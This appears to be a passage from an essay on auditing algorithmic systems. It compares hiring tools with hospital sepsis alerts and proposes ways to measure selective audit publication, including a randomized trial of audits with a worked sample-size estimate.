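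Withdrawing a system is more disruptive for a hospital than for an employer. An employer that drops its hiring tool can go back to reading applications, but a hospital that switches off its sepsis alert needs enough nurses to check patients by hand, which the rural hospital in the earlier example lacked. An audit law for clinical systems should allow intermediate steps, such as a deadline for repairs with extra staff in the meantime.

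### What would settle the question

New York's regulator could measure how selectively employers have published audits by obtaining the existing audits they kept private and comparing them with the published ones. If it also required version numbers, it could check whether vendors change a tool more often after a low ratio than after a high one. Neither comparison would prove that the audits caused the changes, because vendors also update their software for other reasons.

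An experiment like the one in Gujarat could test whether audits change what organisations do. Suppose a health regulator plans to audit every hospital's sepsis alert over several years and randomly assigns the hospitals to three groups. The first group is audited, the second is audited and must correct the findings by a deadline, and the third waits for its audit. After a year, the regulator's engineers disconnect the laboratory feed in a test copy at every hospital, without notice, and time the warning and recovery. If 50% of hospitals pass in one group and 70% in another, the regulator needs about 93 hospitals in each group, or 279 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a 5% risk of a false positive.

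If hospitals that were only audited did no better than those still waiting, but hospitals also given deadlines did better, the sceptics would be right only about audits without consequences. The engineers' test must be separate from the audit, because a hospital can satisfy an auditor by improving its documents without making its system recover any faster.
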